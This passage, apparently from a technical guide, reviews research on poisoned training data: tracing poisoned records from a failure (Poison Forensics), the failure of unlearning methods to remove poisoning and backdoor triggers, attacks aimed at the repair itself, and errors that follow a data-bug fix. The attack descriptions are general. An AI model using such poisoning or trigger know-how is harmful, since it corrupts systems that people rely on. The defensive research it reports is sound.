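Retraining works only if the operator finds nearly all the bad records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments with 1% of the training data manipulated. Retraining without 80% of the manipulated records did not remove the harmful effects, although the rest made up only 0.2% of the original data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the new model can learn the same trigger from poison left in the data.

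### Tracing the records behind a failure

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a way to find the responsible records from one wrong prediction. The operator needs the misclassified input, the model and all its training data. The method works by elimination:

1. For each training record, calculate how the last layer of the network would change if the model had learned nothing from that record.
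2. Divide the records into two groups with similar effects.
3. For each group, adjust a copy of the model so that it forgets the group, and test the copy on the misclassified input.
4. If forgetting a group does not make the model less confident in the wrong answer, treat that group as innocent and set it aside.
5. Divide the remaining records again, and stop when no further group can be set aside.

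Shan and colleagues search for groups of records because one poisoned record often has little effect alone. An established method that estimates each record's influence separately achieved less than 69% precision and recall on one attack. On a larger image dataset, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

The group method had precision of at least 98.4% and recall of at least 96.8% in nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering images and malware. Average running times ranged from two minutes to about three and a half hours. Four countermeasures designed to mislead it reduced precision and recall by less than four percentage points.

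In one test, 5,000 of 50,000 images were poisoned. At the reported precision of 99.5% and recall of 98.9%, the method would miss about 55 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. For another attack, Shan and colleagues found that the poisoned images the method missed had contributed little to the attack. Leaving them out lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of randomly chosen poisoned images.

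These results depend on someone noticing a wrong prediction that the attack caused, and the search finds only the records behind that attack. In the tests where the attacker could change labels, a tenth of the training set was poisoned, which may be far more than an attacker needs. A few false durations in a small customer's history would form a much smaller group and might be harder to separate.

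### Unlearning without full retraining

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effects of chosen records from a trained model with less computation than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under favourable conditions. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.

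One attack was designed to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10. Retraining without the poison gave 89.24% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy after some repairs that take less compute than retraining.

| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 69.62% |
| Train further on the clean images | 87.71% | 86.69% |
| Train a copy to imitate the old model except on the poison | 85.48% | 84.15% |
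| Train only the last layers further on the clean images | 71.20% | 63.80% |
| Reset the last layers and train them again | 49.90% | 43.26% |
| Reverse the training steps for the poisoned images | 10% | 10% |

Further training on clean images repaired most of this damage, but three of the methods left the model worse than if it had not been repaired. Further training usually failed against attacks on specific inputs, even when overall accuracy stayed high. No method matched retraining across the different attacks.

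The team also tested for hidden traces by adding random noise to some training records, saving a copy, and measuring whether the model still responded to the noise after unlearning. Most methods had done well on a standard test of whether a model had trained on a given record, but the noise test showed that none had removed the records' influence completely.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations and support them with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned records move a model further than random clean records do, so a small amount of computation may not be enough to move it back. Poisoned records also move the model in directions that clean records barely affect, as in the earlier example of a model with one parameter per customer.

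Other studies also show that results depend heavily on the attack. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parameters most closely tied to the bad records, removed one trigger attack when researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. Pawelczyk and colleagues included this method among their eight but tested it on other attacks. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average accuracy lost to unlearning from 5.68% to 1.41%. A later evaluation, *MUBox* (2025), found that success varied with the type and setting of the attack. One method could no longer preserve accuracy when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

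An attacker can also target the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that they can submit data designed to slow down certain unlearning methods, and then request its deletion.

### The second error after a repair

Once a model has adapted to a fault, repairing the fault can make its predictions wrong again, as in the example of the Facebook app's audio. Suppose the job service predicts durations from file size, and the correct rule is 4 minutes per gigabyte. A bug then halves every logged file size. A job on a 10-gigabyte file still takes 40 minutes, but the file now appears as 5 gigabytes, so the model predicts 20. After retraining on the faulty sizes, the model learns a rule of 8 minutes per gigabyte and predicts correctly again. When engineers fix the bug, the file appears as 10 gigabytes and the model predicts 80 minutes.

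The size of this second error depends on the training window. The table shows predictions for the same 40-minute job, assuming that the bug lasts ten days, that the service fits the rule by least squares every night, and that each day's jobs are alike.

| Time | 3-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the fault | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Just before the repair | 40 minutes | 22 minutes |
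| Just after the repair | 80 minutes | 44 minutes |
| One day later | 53 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Three days later | 40 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Thirty days later | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

The short window adapts to the fault and then causes a large, brief error after the repair. The long window causes a smaller error that takes a month to disappear completely.

The best time to roll back therefore depends on which part of the record is wrong. If the fault affects only outcomes, such as durations logged in seconds, new inputs are still correct and the operator should restore the older model immediately. If it affects inputs, the older model will also make mistakes until the source is fixed, so the operator should restore it when the repair goes live. Before the next retraining, the operator also needs to double or delete the faulty sizes in the log.

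A fix to a mobile app takes effect gradually because users install the new version at different times. For a while, some phones send correct values and others send faulty ones, and neither the old model nor the adapted one suits both. If each record includes the app version, the service can correct the faulty values before they reach the model.
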